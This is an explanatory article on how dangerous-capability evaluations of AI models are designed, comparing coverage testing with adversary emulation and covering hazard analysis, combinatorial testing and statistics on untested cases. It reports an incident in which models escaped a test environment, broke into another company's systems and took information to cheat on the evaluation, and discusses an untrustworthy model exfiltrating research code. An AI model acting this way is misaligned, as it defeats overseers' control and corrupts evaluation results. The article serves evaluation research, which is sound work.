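# Exhaustive coverage and adversary emulation in dangerous capability evaluation

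## What are the two ways to test a model for dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model could enable severe harm, either through misuse or by acting on its own. Developers, government institutes and outside testing firms run these evaluations on the most capable general-purpose models, usually before release. Most of the work concerns chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and unsupervised AI research. Testers can use two basic designs. A coverage evaluation lists the ways a model could contribute to harm and tests as many of them as possible. An adversary emulation imitates an attacker with specified skills, resources and time, and measures how far that attacker gets with the model.

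Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper focuses on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine abilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself elsewhere and keep itself running). Models pick up abilities in training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, so developers have to test for them.

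According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a barrier that keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm. An impressive skill is therefore not necessarily dangerous. Whether harm follows also depends on many other factors, including the user's intent and any filters on the model's output. *FUSE* (2026), a testing framework for language models, leaves those factors out and measures only the potential for harm.

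### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate people. Dangerous capability evaluations don't measure propensity, because a malicious user can supply the intent. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming the model is misused or pursues unintended goals.

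Sometimes capability and propensity combine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, but a criminal would want the skills they used.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account from earlier work, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A test shows only what the system did during that test, which may be less than it can do. Evaluators try to close this gap through elicitation, using better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been in use for many months before researchers found that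 prompting it to reason step by step considerably improved its performance. Ordinary models also refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal can look like inability. Evaluators therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply even with harmful requests.

### From threat model to release decision

Evaluators begin with a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm, by which steps, and where a model would help. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts one step earlier, with the decision that the results will inform. In its example, a decision maker must choose whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. Because the attackers are insiders, evaluators don't need to test whether the system can research the target from outside, but they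 still need to test whether it can move from one machine to another inside the network. Gekker and colleagues then define the danger level as producing code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10 percent of attempts. They want experts to agree on such a figure during the design phase, so that nobody argues about it after seeing the results.

The threat model also has to state what the attacker already has. Evaluators define uplift as how much a model improves an actor's chance of success compared with not having the model. A model that explains uranium enrichment may help a state that owns centrifuges, but it gives no usable help to a person without them.

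Testers cannot cause the harm they are testing for, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve hidden text.

The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has committed in advance to stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, reports that the large American developers have converged on two thresholds for cyber risks. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can complete an attack from start to finish without human intervention. The Forum's members, which include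 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have not agreed on what "significantly" means.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through this process in 2026. Before its release, OpenAI announced that strong preliminary test results meant it could not rule out the "Critical" level, the highest in its framework for cyber capability. Further evaluation put the model at that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on September 3 with strengthened protections. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release after a large jump in capabilities, and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work.

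The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 without a finding of danger, because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. The evidence a developer needs depends on what it wants to claim. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may justify restricting access, however rarely it happens. Claiming that a model cannot give such help requires far more evidence, and the choice between coverage and emulation matters most for that claim.

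### One hospital, two teams

Suppose a lab asks whether its new model could help a small criminal group break into a hospital network and hold the patient records to ransom.

A coverage team would take the attack apart. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report sorts the skills that evaluators currently test into six areas:

- gathering information about a target
- deceiving its staff
- writing malicious code
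- finding and exploiting flaws
- using standard security tools
- operating inside a network

The team might cross these six with five kinds of hospital system: patient records, e-mail, remote access for staff, connected medical devices and backups. That gives a grid of thirty cells, each holding one or more failure modes, which are distinct ways the model could contribute to harm. For each failure mode the team writes questions or small tasks, preferably in several versions, because even a slight change, such as a different code style, can alter a model's success rate. Most of the tests run automatically. The completed grid shows where the model performs like an expert, where it fails, and which cells the team didn't manage to test.

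An emulation team would start by writing a profile of the criminals, called an actor profile, which sets their skills, money, time, tools and access to the model. The profile might describe three people, one of whom can write simple programs, with a few thousand dollars, two months and an ordinary paid account. The team would then build a copy of a hospital network on isolated machines (security specialists call this a cyber range), fill it with invented patient records, and recruit groups who fit the profile to attack it. Half of the groups would have the model, and half would have only the internet and the usual tools. The team would compare how many groups reached the records with and without the model, how long they took, and where the others got stuck. In a cheaper variant, the model attacks the range alone, through software that lets it issue commands.

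The two teams could examine the same model and disagree. The model might do well in 28 of the 30 cells, but the recruits might still fail because they cannot recognise a wrong answer or recover when a step fails. Or the model might be unusually good at attacking a medical device, which the grid would reveal but the range would miss if every group started with e-mail, failed, and never thought to try the device. The range can also overstate the danger, because many cyber ranges have no defenders and a group that succeeds there may do less well against a hospital with security staff.

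### Where the designs come from

Coverage comes from safety engineering. In 1949 the United States military issued MIL-P-1629, a procedure for listing each way a piece of equipment could fail and working out the consequences. Later hazard-analysis methods extended this to whole systems and their operators. Joan Miller and Clifford Maloney introduced a similar idea for software in 1963, describing how to choose test cases that together exercise every part of a program. The aviation standard DO-178B of 1992 required measurements of this kind for the most critical flight software. The branches in a program can be counted, so testers can report that they reached, say, 95 percent of them. Nobody has such a count for the ways a language model could help a criminal. Gekker and colleagues consider it impractical to build a test suite that contains even just all software vulnerabilities.

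Adversary emulation began in the military. In American war games during the Cold War, a "red" team played the Soviet side. The practice moved to computers, and in 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell reported to the Air Force how they had broken into Multics, an operating system with unusually strong security for its time. Financial regulators later made the imitation more exact. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which began in 2014, specialists first study which attackers are likely to target a given bank, and testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, European Union law has required financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo these threat-led penetration tests, generally at least every three years.

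A bank uses imitation attackers to learn about its own defences. AI evaluators have adapted this test to learn how much a model helps attackers, and the hospital network only stands in for a real target. The emulation team in the example therefore needs comparison groups that work without the model, whereas a bank can learn what it needs from a single team of attackers.

Computer security had already combined the two traditions. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began its ATT&CK catalogue of intruders' techniques in 2013 so that its staff could imitate intruders more faithfully. Security teams now also use the catalogue as a checklist, and AI developers draw on it for their threat models.

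### A scale and three common types of assessment

Coverage and emulation are best thought of as two ends of a scale, and few evaluators describe all their work as one or the other. Shevlane and colleagues, for example, wanted a portfolio of tests that covers as many plausible threat models as possible, and in the same table they asked for researchers who deliberately look for worrying results. Calling a test "red-teaming" does not show where it falls on the scale, because in AI the term can mean any systematic search for weaknesses or potential misuse, with or without a particular attacker in mind.

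The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) offers a more useful division into three types. The Forum does not rank them by coverage or realism, but each has a fairly clear place on the scale.

| Type of assessment | What the lab would do in the hospital case | Time and effort | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the new model's scores on cybersecurity benchmarks with those of an earlier model it had judged safe enough to release | Days, mostly automated | Nearer to coverage |
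| Bottleneck | Ask experts which steps stop most criminal groups, and test whether the model gets a group past them | A few days to a couple of weeks, longer if the findings are unclear | Middle |
| Threat simulation | Have people or the model itself attempt a large part of the break-in on a replica network | Very resource-intensive, and not feasible for every model | Emulation |

A relative assessment resembles coverage only in that it asks many questions across a wide area. Nobody has to list the ways of doing harm, because the lab relies on its earlier judgment of another model. The new model must be either weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, or about as strong as one that specific safeguards made safe, in which case it will get similar safeguards. If the earlier judgment was wrong, the error carries over. A bottleneck assessment does need a list, though a short one, of steps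 that experts think most actors cannot get past without help. As the tested steps grow longer and more realistic, the assessment becomes more like threat simulation, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there isn't always a precise line between the two.

The Forum suggests starting with the type that takes the fewest resources. A relative assessment is usually enough for a model well behind the most capable ones. If it cannot show that the new model is below the threshold, the lab moves on to assessing bottlenecks. If the model appears to remove every bottleneck the experts can identify, the lab runs a threat simulation to estimate the size of the risk and check whether the planned safeguards would be adequate.

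This order saves money, but a lab imitates an attacker only if it is still concerned after the cheaper tests. If the experts picked the wrong bottleneck for hospital break-ins, a model could fail that test and not be tested further, even though it would have helped the criminals in some other way. The Forum presents the sequence as a conceptual guide and expects labs to run different types of tests in parallel or go back and forth between them. It also sees value in trials with human participants at any stage, partly to check the experts' assumptions about bottlenecks.

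## How does a coverage evaluation build its list?

The hospital team got its thirty cells by crossing six attacker skills with five hospital systems. Other skills or systems would have produced a different grid, and the team could have filled every cell of either grid without noticing an omission. A coverage evaluation therefore depends heavily on how evaluators build the list. They first decide which system and harms are in scope. Then they identify hazards, sort them into categories, write tests for each category, run them, and report which categories they covered.

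### From one harm to a thousand test items

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) works through the early steps for a single harm, an attack with a bacterial weapon. The team drafted an outline of such an attack from earlier research, and ten biosecurity experts checked it for missing or misconceived parts. The resulting outline has nine categories, divided into 27 elements. The categories cover operational matters, such as choosing a target, as well as laboratory work, because models can help with both.

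The same experts then broke the elements down into 117 tasks. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful, noted whether it applied to every such attack or only to some, and estimated how much a language model could help with it. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. At least three people worked on each task, and five on tasks where the experts expected AI to help most. The researchers removed duplicates, unclear questions, questions that anyone could easily answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

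Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) then turned the questions into a benchmark in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*. They gathered more than 7,000 candidate items from online prompt writing, red-teaming and existing benchmarks, and kept 1,010 after removing duplicates and items that would not reveal uplift. Each of these is linked to a place in the original list.

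Those links affect how evaluators can interpret a score. Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that take the same 100 questions. Suppose the questions fall into ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk. The first model answers 40 correctly, four in every group. The second answers 50 correctly, getting everything right in five groups and nothing in the rest. Which model is more dangerous depends on what those five groups measure, and the totals don't show that. A model could even fail three quarters of a benchmark and still be dangerous, if the quarter it got right added up to fairly complete instructions for one task.

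The categories also need to be of the same kind. A list that contains both "phishing" and "financial loss" will count some events twice, because phishing is a method and financial loss is a consequence. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), avoids this with three separate lists: 8 sources of risk, 14 ways for the agent to fail, and 10 kinds of harm. Taking one item from each list gives 1,120 combinations, though some may not be realistic.

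Different categories call for different tests. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), testers can partly automate the replay of known misuse attempts, but people must still do some of the work of finding new ones. For the final step, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, provides example text that ties each test to a threat model. Its sample report describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 and acknowledges that a laboratory benchmark used to assess this threat does not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

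### Engineering methods for finding hazards

Ackerman's team relied on experts to notice what was missing. Safety engineers have more formal procedures for this, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reviews those most relevant to AI.

The oldest method in common use is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which grew out of a 1949 military procedure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) summarises it in three steps: list the functions of a system or the steps of a process, work out how each can go wrong, and identify the cause and impact of each failure. An extended version ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI by looking for failures in data, models, tools, human organisations and governance, as well as failures that adversaries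 cause. Agents can also fail in planning and action, and groups of agents can fail to communicate.

FMEA fits dangerous capability evaluation a little awkwardly because it was designed for parts that malfunction, and a model can help criminals break into a hospital without malfunctioning. Evaluators can adapt it by listing the steps of an attack instead of the parts of the model, then considering how a model could make each step easier.

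A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards. In the hospital case, the analysts would put "criminals hold the patient records to ransom" at the top. Below it they would write the conditions that must all hold, joined by AND: the group gets into the network, reaches the records, and stops the hospital from restoring them. Under the first condition they would write two ways of getting in, joined by OR: deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. The analysts can then read off the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the harm. This simplified tree has two, one for each way in.

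Cut sets help evaluators interpret results as well as write tests. A model that can do everything in one cut set may be more worrying than a model with a higher total score that fails at a step included in every cut set. Analysts can also work forwards with an event tree, which starts from an event such as the release of a model and branches at each point where a defence could hold or fail.

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, addresses a weakness in these older methods, which is that accidents can happen when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex systems that include software and people. The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action they consider four possibilities:

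- nobody takes the action when it is needed
- somebody takes it when it causes harm
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- it lasts for the wrong length of time

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could come about.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automated insulin system, and image generators used by artists. The steps still worked, with adjustments for the opacity of the models and the complexity of their output. One difficulty was that people often disagree about which outcomes of an AI system are unacceptable, whereas everyone agrees that an aeroplane should not crash. This is less of a problem for dangerous capability evaluations, which concern harms that few people would defend.

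### An application to frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI company that lets a possibly untrustworthy model work on its research code, where the model might send secret code out of the company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting) for this situation. Mylius started from 18 hazards, chose one for closer study, and traced the causes of four unsafe control actions.

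The analysis revealed factors that the earlier sketch had not made explicit. For example, commercial pressure could delay a shutdown, and the security staff might lack the authority to insist on one. The company might wrongly assume that its human reviewers would resist manipulation, or assume without checking that a technical safeguard had worked. Several of these causes lie outside the model, so an evaluator who listed only model skills would have missed them.

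This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and no second team spent the same time brainstorming without STPA. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things. Mylius read the leading AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025 and found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic procedure for identifying hazards. Mylius suggests STPA mainly as a complement to existing methods and a check on their coverage.

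For capability testing, the most useful output may be a list of assumptions. If a safeguard works only while the model lacks a certain skill, evaluators know to test for that skill. The analysis need not take very much work. Mylius cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had led to at least four major incidents. Earlier analysis would probably have prevented those incidents.

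### Counting combinations

Even with a good list, evaluators must decide which combinations of conditions to test. Suppose the hospital team varies ten factors, such as the target system, the language of the request, the user's expertise and the tools available to the model, and gives each factor four values. That makes 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per test, running them all in sequence would take about two years.

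Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 value pairs to cover. A single test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 value pairs, which means the team needs at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 tests.

Sixteen tests are slightly too few. They would be enough to cover every pair of values only if no pair occurred twice. Each value would then appear in exactly four tests, so the first test would share its value for each of the ten factors with three other tests, and those three would be different for every factor. That would require 30 other tests, but there are only 15.

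In practice, a few dozen tests are enough to cover every pair. SigmaZone, a software vendor, compares tools on a much larger problem with 61 factors, 15 of which have four values. The tools cover all its pairs with 28 to 41 tests. Since that problem includes more than ten four-valued factors, the same tests would also cover the hospital team's pairs.

The saving depends on the assumption that failures come from single values or from interactions between a few factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards agency NIST, calls this the interaction rule. NIST's studies found that one or two factors caused most software failures, and NIST has not seen a failure that needed more than six. But covering pairs is often not enough. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives figures for a web server in which single values caused about 40 percent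 of failures and pairs another 30 percent, so tests that covered every pair could still have missed almost a third. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors where strong assurance is needed, but does not guarantee that this will find every defect.

The hospital team's costs would rise quickly if it followed that advice:

| Factors in each combination | Value combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests |
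|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |
| 10 (everything) | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Testers can also measure an existing set of tests by its combinatorial coverage, the share of possible value combinations of a given size that the tests include. SoS-VO's *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft left about 6 percent of pairs of values untested. A set of open-source tests for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, left more than half of the pairs untested.

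Applying this to language models requires care. The evidence for the interaction rule comes mostly from conventional software, and *TestifAI* (2026), which tests neural networks, describes the rule as an assumption of the method. A long attack may succeed only if many conditions hold together, and tests of pairs could easily miss such an attack. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that testers also have to divide continuous quantities into a finite set of values. Dividing a user's expertise into four grades, for example, is arbitrary.

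The choice of factors can change the result even more. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about pictures. Suppose testers have 16 ways to alter a picture and 16 ways to alter the question. If they treat these as two factors, they need 256 tests to cover all pairs. If they instead describe each alteration by its type and its strength, with four values for each, they have four factors and can report the same 100 percent pair coverage with 16 tests.

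Higher coverage doesn't necessarily help testers find more problems, either. M$^3$-Test cites earlier work in which higher neuron coverage, a measure of how many of a network's internal units the tests activate, did not reliably lead to finding more defects. Combinatorial coverage is a good way to choose tests from a list, but it can't show that the list contains the right factors.

### Tests written by language models

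Writing tests by hand is slow, and language models now do much of it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes S-Eval, a system that generated more than 220,000 prompts in English and Chinese for 102 types of risk. This is over 2,000 prompts per type, far more than experts could write. But if the people who drew up the categories overlooked a risk, generating more prompts mostly produces a larger set of tests with the same gap.

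Newer systems also build small working environments for testing agents. *ASEval* (2026) pairs each scenario with each risk category. For each pair, language models create realistic files, tools and a conversation in which the risk could plausibly arise. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) presents a system called VERA, which takes one entry from each of several taxonomies and has a language model combine them into a specific safety violation. VERA then builds a starting situation and a check for whether the violation occurred. It discards cases where the check would depend on the agent's internal reasoning.

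*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures what a more systematic generator adds to existing benchmarks. Its system, SafeAudit, gives a language model a description of an agent's tools. The model first lists sequences of actions that a real user might trigger and considers where each could go wrong. It then turns each sequence into concrete tests, varying the user's job and how many decisions the user leaves to the agent. In the main experiments, it wrote 25 sequences with 20 tests each.

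To check whether the generated tests were new, the researchers derived short safety rules from the unsafe cases in an existing benchmark and gave them to the agent one after another. If the agent still behaved unsafely in a generated test, they counted that test as uncovered. This measures novelty better than comparing wording does, since two tests can look different but expose the same weakness.

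Listing the possible sequences of actions before writing tests seems to add breadth. SafeAudit does this, and in one email environment with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 56 percent of its tests were uncovered. The figure was 32 percent when a language model wrote unsafe cases directly and 40 percent when it worked from a list of eight risk categories. Across 12 environments and three agents, SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of 36 comparisons.

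The percentages are shares of the tests that SafeAudit wrote, so they don't show what fraction of all unsafe behaviour the benchmark missed. The rate rose with the number of tests and then levelled off, which could mean that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of test, not that few hazards remained. With GPT-5 as the agent, the rates were only 7 to 13 percent. The judge model is about 91.5 percent accurate, so its errors could account for a good part of those rates. A second judge also ranked SafeAudit first, but those tests used a weaker agent.

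These systems mainly test whether an agent behaves safely, and SafeAudit does not even assume a malicious user. Dangerous capability evaluations could use their method of producing tests, but experts would still have to decide whether each generated task represents a real step towards harm. For comparison, the bacterial benchmark's developers discarded roughly six of every seven candidate items.

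Automation could be especially useful for replacing tests that have become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models. Models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. A broad list full of easy questions can therefore look thorough but provide little information about new models.

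### A list without a specification

The main objection to coverage is that a general-purpose model has no specification against which a list could be complete. An engineer analysing a pump knows what it is for and what its parts do. Developers produce a model by fitting it to data, and *The Role of Risk Modeling* explains that they have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. Evaluators therefore have no document from which to derive everything the model can do. A coverage figure describes only the evaluators' own grid, and estimating what lies outside it is a separate problem.

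It is also hard for developers to anticipate what attackers would do. Ackerman and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody who develops biological threat benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. Developers must therefore reason from past cases, and a real attacker may be more motivated than they are to find an unusual route.

Listing the steps of the attack instead of the abilities of the model makes the problem more manageable, because an attacker still has to complete certain tasks however the model works inside. Ackerman's team asked its experts for core tasks that would change little for at least five years, regardless of new technology. Google DeepMind's framework for cyberattacks similarly follows the stages an attacker goes through. The problem remains, though, because a capable model might open up a route that makes some of those tasks unnecessary.

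An incomplete list can still be useful if it has a clear structure. An outside expert can look at nine categories and point out that a tenth is missing, which is much harder with thousands of unsorted questions. If a new technique changes one task, evaluators can revise that part and keep the rest. Similarly, Gekker and colleagues say it is often unfeasible to list every threat model in advance, and recommend refining the list as testing continues. They also want tests to overlap, so that one lucky success or unlucky failure does not decide the result.

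Ackerman's team published the categories and elements of the bacterial list but restricted the 117 tasks to vetted users, because the full ordered list could guide an attack. Most outsiders can therefore check whether the list omits a whole category, but not whether the tasks within each category are complete.

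## What do clean results say about untested cases?

However carefully a team builds its list, it can run only a limited number of tests, while a released model may receive billions of requests. Suppose the hospital team runs 3,000 tests and the model gives no dangerous help in any of them. If the tests resemble the requests the model will receive, the team can use statistics to estimate how often it might still give such help in response to untested requests. This assumption is often reasonable for accidents, but rarely for deliberate misuse.

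### The rule of three

Call a test a failure if the model gives dangerous help, and let p be the probability of a failure in any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely, so the team can rule out high values of p. By convention, it rules out every value that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left is the 95 percent upper bound, which satisfies

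(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If people then used the model ten million times in similar ways, the results would be consistent with 10,000 failures. The true rate could also be zero, and the tests can't distinguish between these possibilities.

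Drug developers use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require it for setting an upper limit on the risk. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI test suites, including AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. The exact formula gives these bounds:

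| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this leaves room for in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass every prompt in a 520-prompt benchmark about 95 percent of the time, so a clean run is almost no evidence against a failure rate that low. Kaur also compares how much a clean run and a single failure should each change a tester's mind about whether a model fails at a given rate or at half that rate. With 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence if the given rate is above about 0.13 percent, and a single failure is stronger if it is below that.

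These bounds are too optimistic if the tests aren't independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the hospital team's 3,000 tests count as about 880 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1 to roughly 0.34 percent.

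What the testers count also matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Kaur points out that readers cannot work out what share of these responses was harmful, a figure closer to what users would experience.

### Failure modes nobody has seen yet

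The rule of three applies only when every test is clean. In practice, a team usually finds some failures, guards against them, and then wants to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new failure mode. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of failure modes seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

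This works because each test can be treated as if it came last. It would then have revealed a new failure mode only if no other test had revealed that mode. The share of tests that meet this condition is the number of modes seen once, divided by n, and it is a good guess at the chance that the next test will reveal a new mode.

If the hospital team runs 2,000 tests and sees 12 failure modes exactly once each, the estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6 percent. In ten million similar uses, that would mean about 60,000 failures of kinds the team had never seen. The 0.6 percent is the combined rate for all the unseen modes. It could come from a dozen modes that each occur once in 2,000 uses, or from 600 that each occur once in 100,000.

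Software-testing researchers have developed this idea further than AI evaluators have. Marcel Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats testing as a search for new species. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but can estimate how many from the number of species seen only once or twice. Böhme applies this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to software and checks for crashes. He counts each distinct path that an input takes through the code as a species.

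In one example, Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, no input had crashed the library, and the chance of a new path had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Böhme could then expect to wait 15 minutes for the next new path, up from a minute and a half at 12 hours.

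The estimate is informative even without any failures, because Böhme counts an input that crashes as a different species from one that doesn't. The first crash would be a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper bound on the chance of a crash. AI evaluators could similarly sort all of a model's answers into kinds, including harmless ones, and track how often a new kind appears.

Böhme also estimates the number of undiscovered species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen once and twice. After 12 hours of fuzzing the image library, this implied a total of about 6,400 paths. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was nearly a fifth too high.

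A figure like this can still improve on current practice. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) recalls meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, and testers relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop.

Later work has found that estimates of residual risk can be too low or too high. Many fuzzers learn from what they have already found, and Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, show that this makes the chance of discovering a specific error rise over time. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that older methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that Good-Turing can also give estimates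 that are much too high, because parts of a program depend on one another and one new input can reach many of them at once. Human testers of AI models also learn from earlier successes, so underestimation is probably a problem for them too.

AI evaluators also tend to have far less data. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) discusses a language model that answered the same question 15 times. Its answers had six different meanings, and three of these appeared only once, so the estimate for unseen meanings is 20 percent. If one of those three had appeared twice, the estimate would have been 13 percent. The hospital team's 12 modes could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, which would have made the estimate 0.4 or 0.8 percent.

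The estimate also depends on how the team sorts failures. If the team treats every small variation as a separate mode, almost every failure will be unique and the estimate will be close to the total failure rate. If it uses a few broad categories, the estimate may fall to zero. No version of the method covers failures that the testers wouldn't recognise, such as subtly useful advice that an automatic judge marks as harmless. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts Good-Turing to machine-learning systems, observes that researchers have done relatively little to connect Good-Turing with deployment risks.

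### Forecasting the riskiest request

Both methods so far treat each test as a pass or fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, gets more information by measuring how close each test came to failing. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a request that it refuses in one test might still succeed once in a thousand tries. The researchers call a request's probability of producing the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability.

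Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. The researchers therefore estimate how high the highest will be when the model receives many more requests than they tested. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, suggests that among the highest scores

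log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the score ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which about one request in n should exceed. They can therefore use 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest score among 100,000.

The researchers tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A helpful-only model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used small subsets to forecast the riskiest request in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of models and sizes, 72 percent were. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to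 all the scores.

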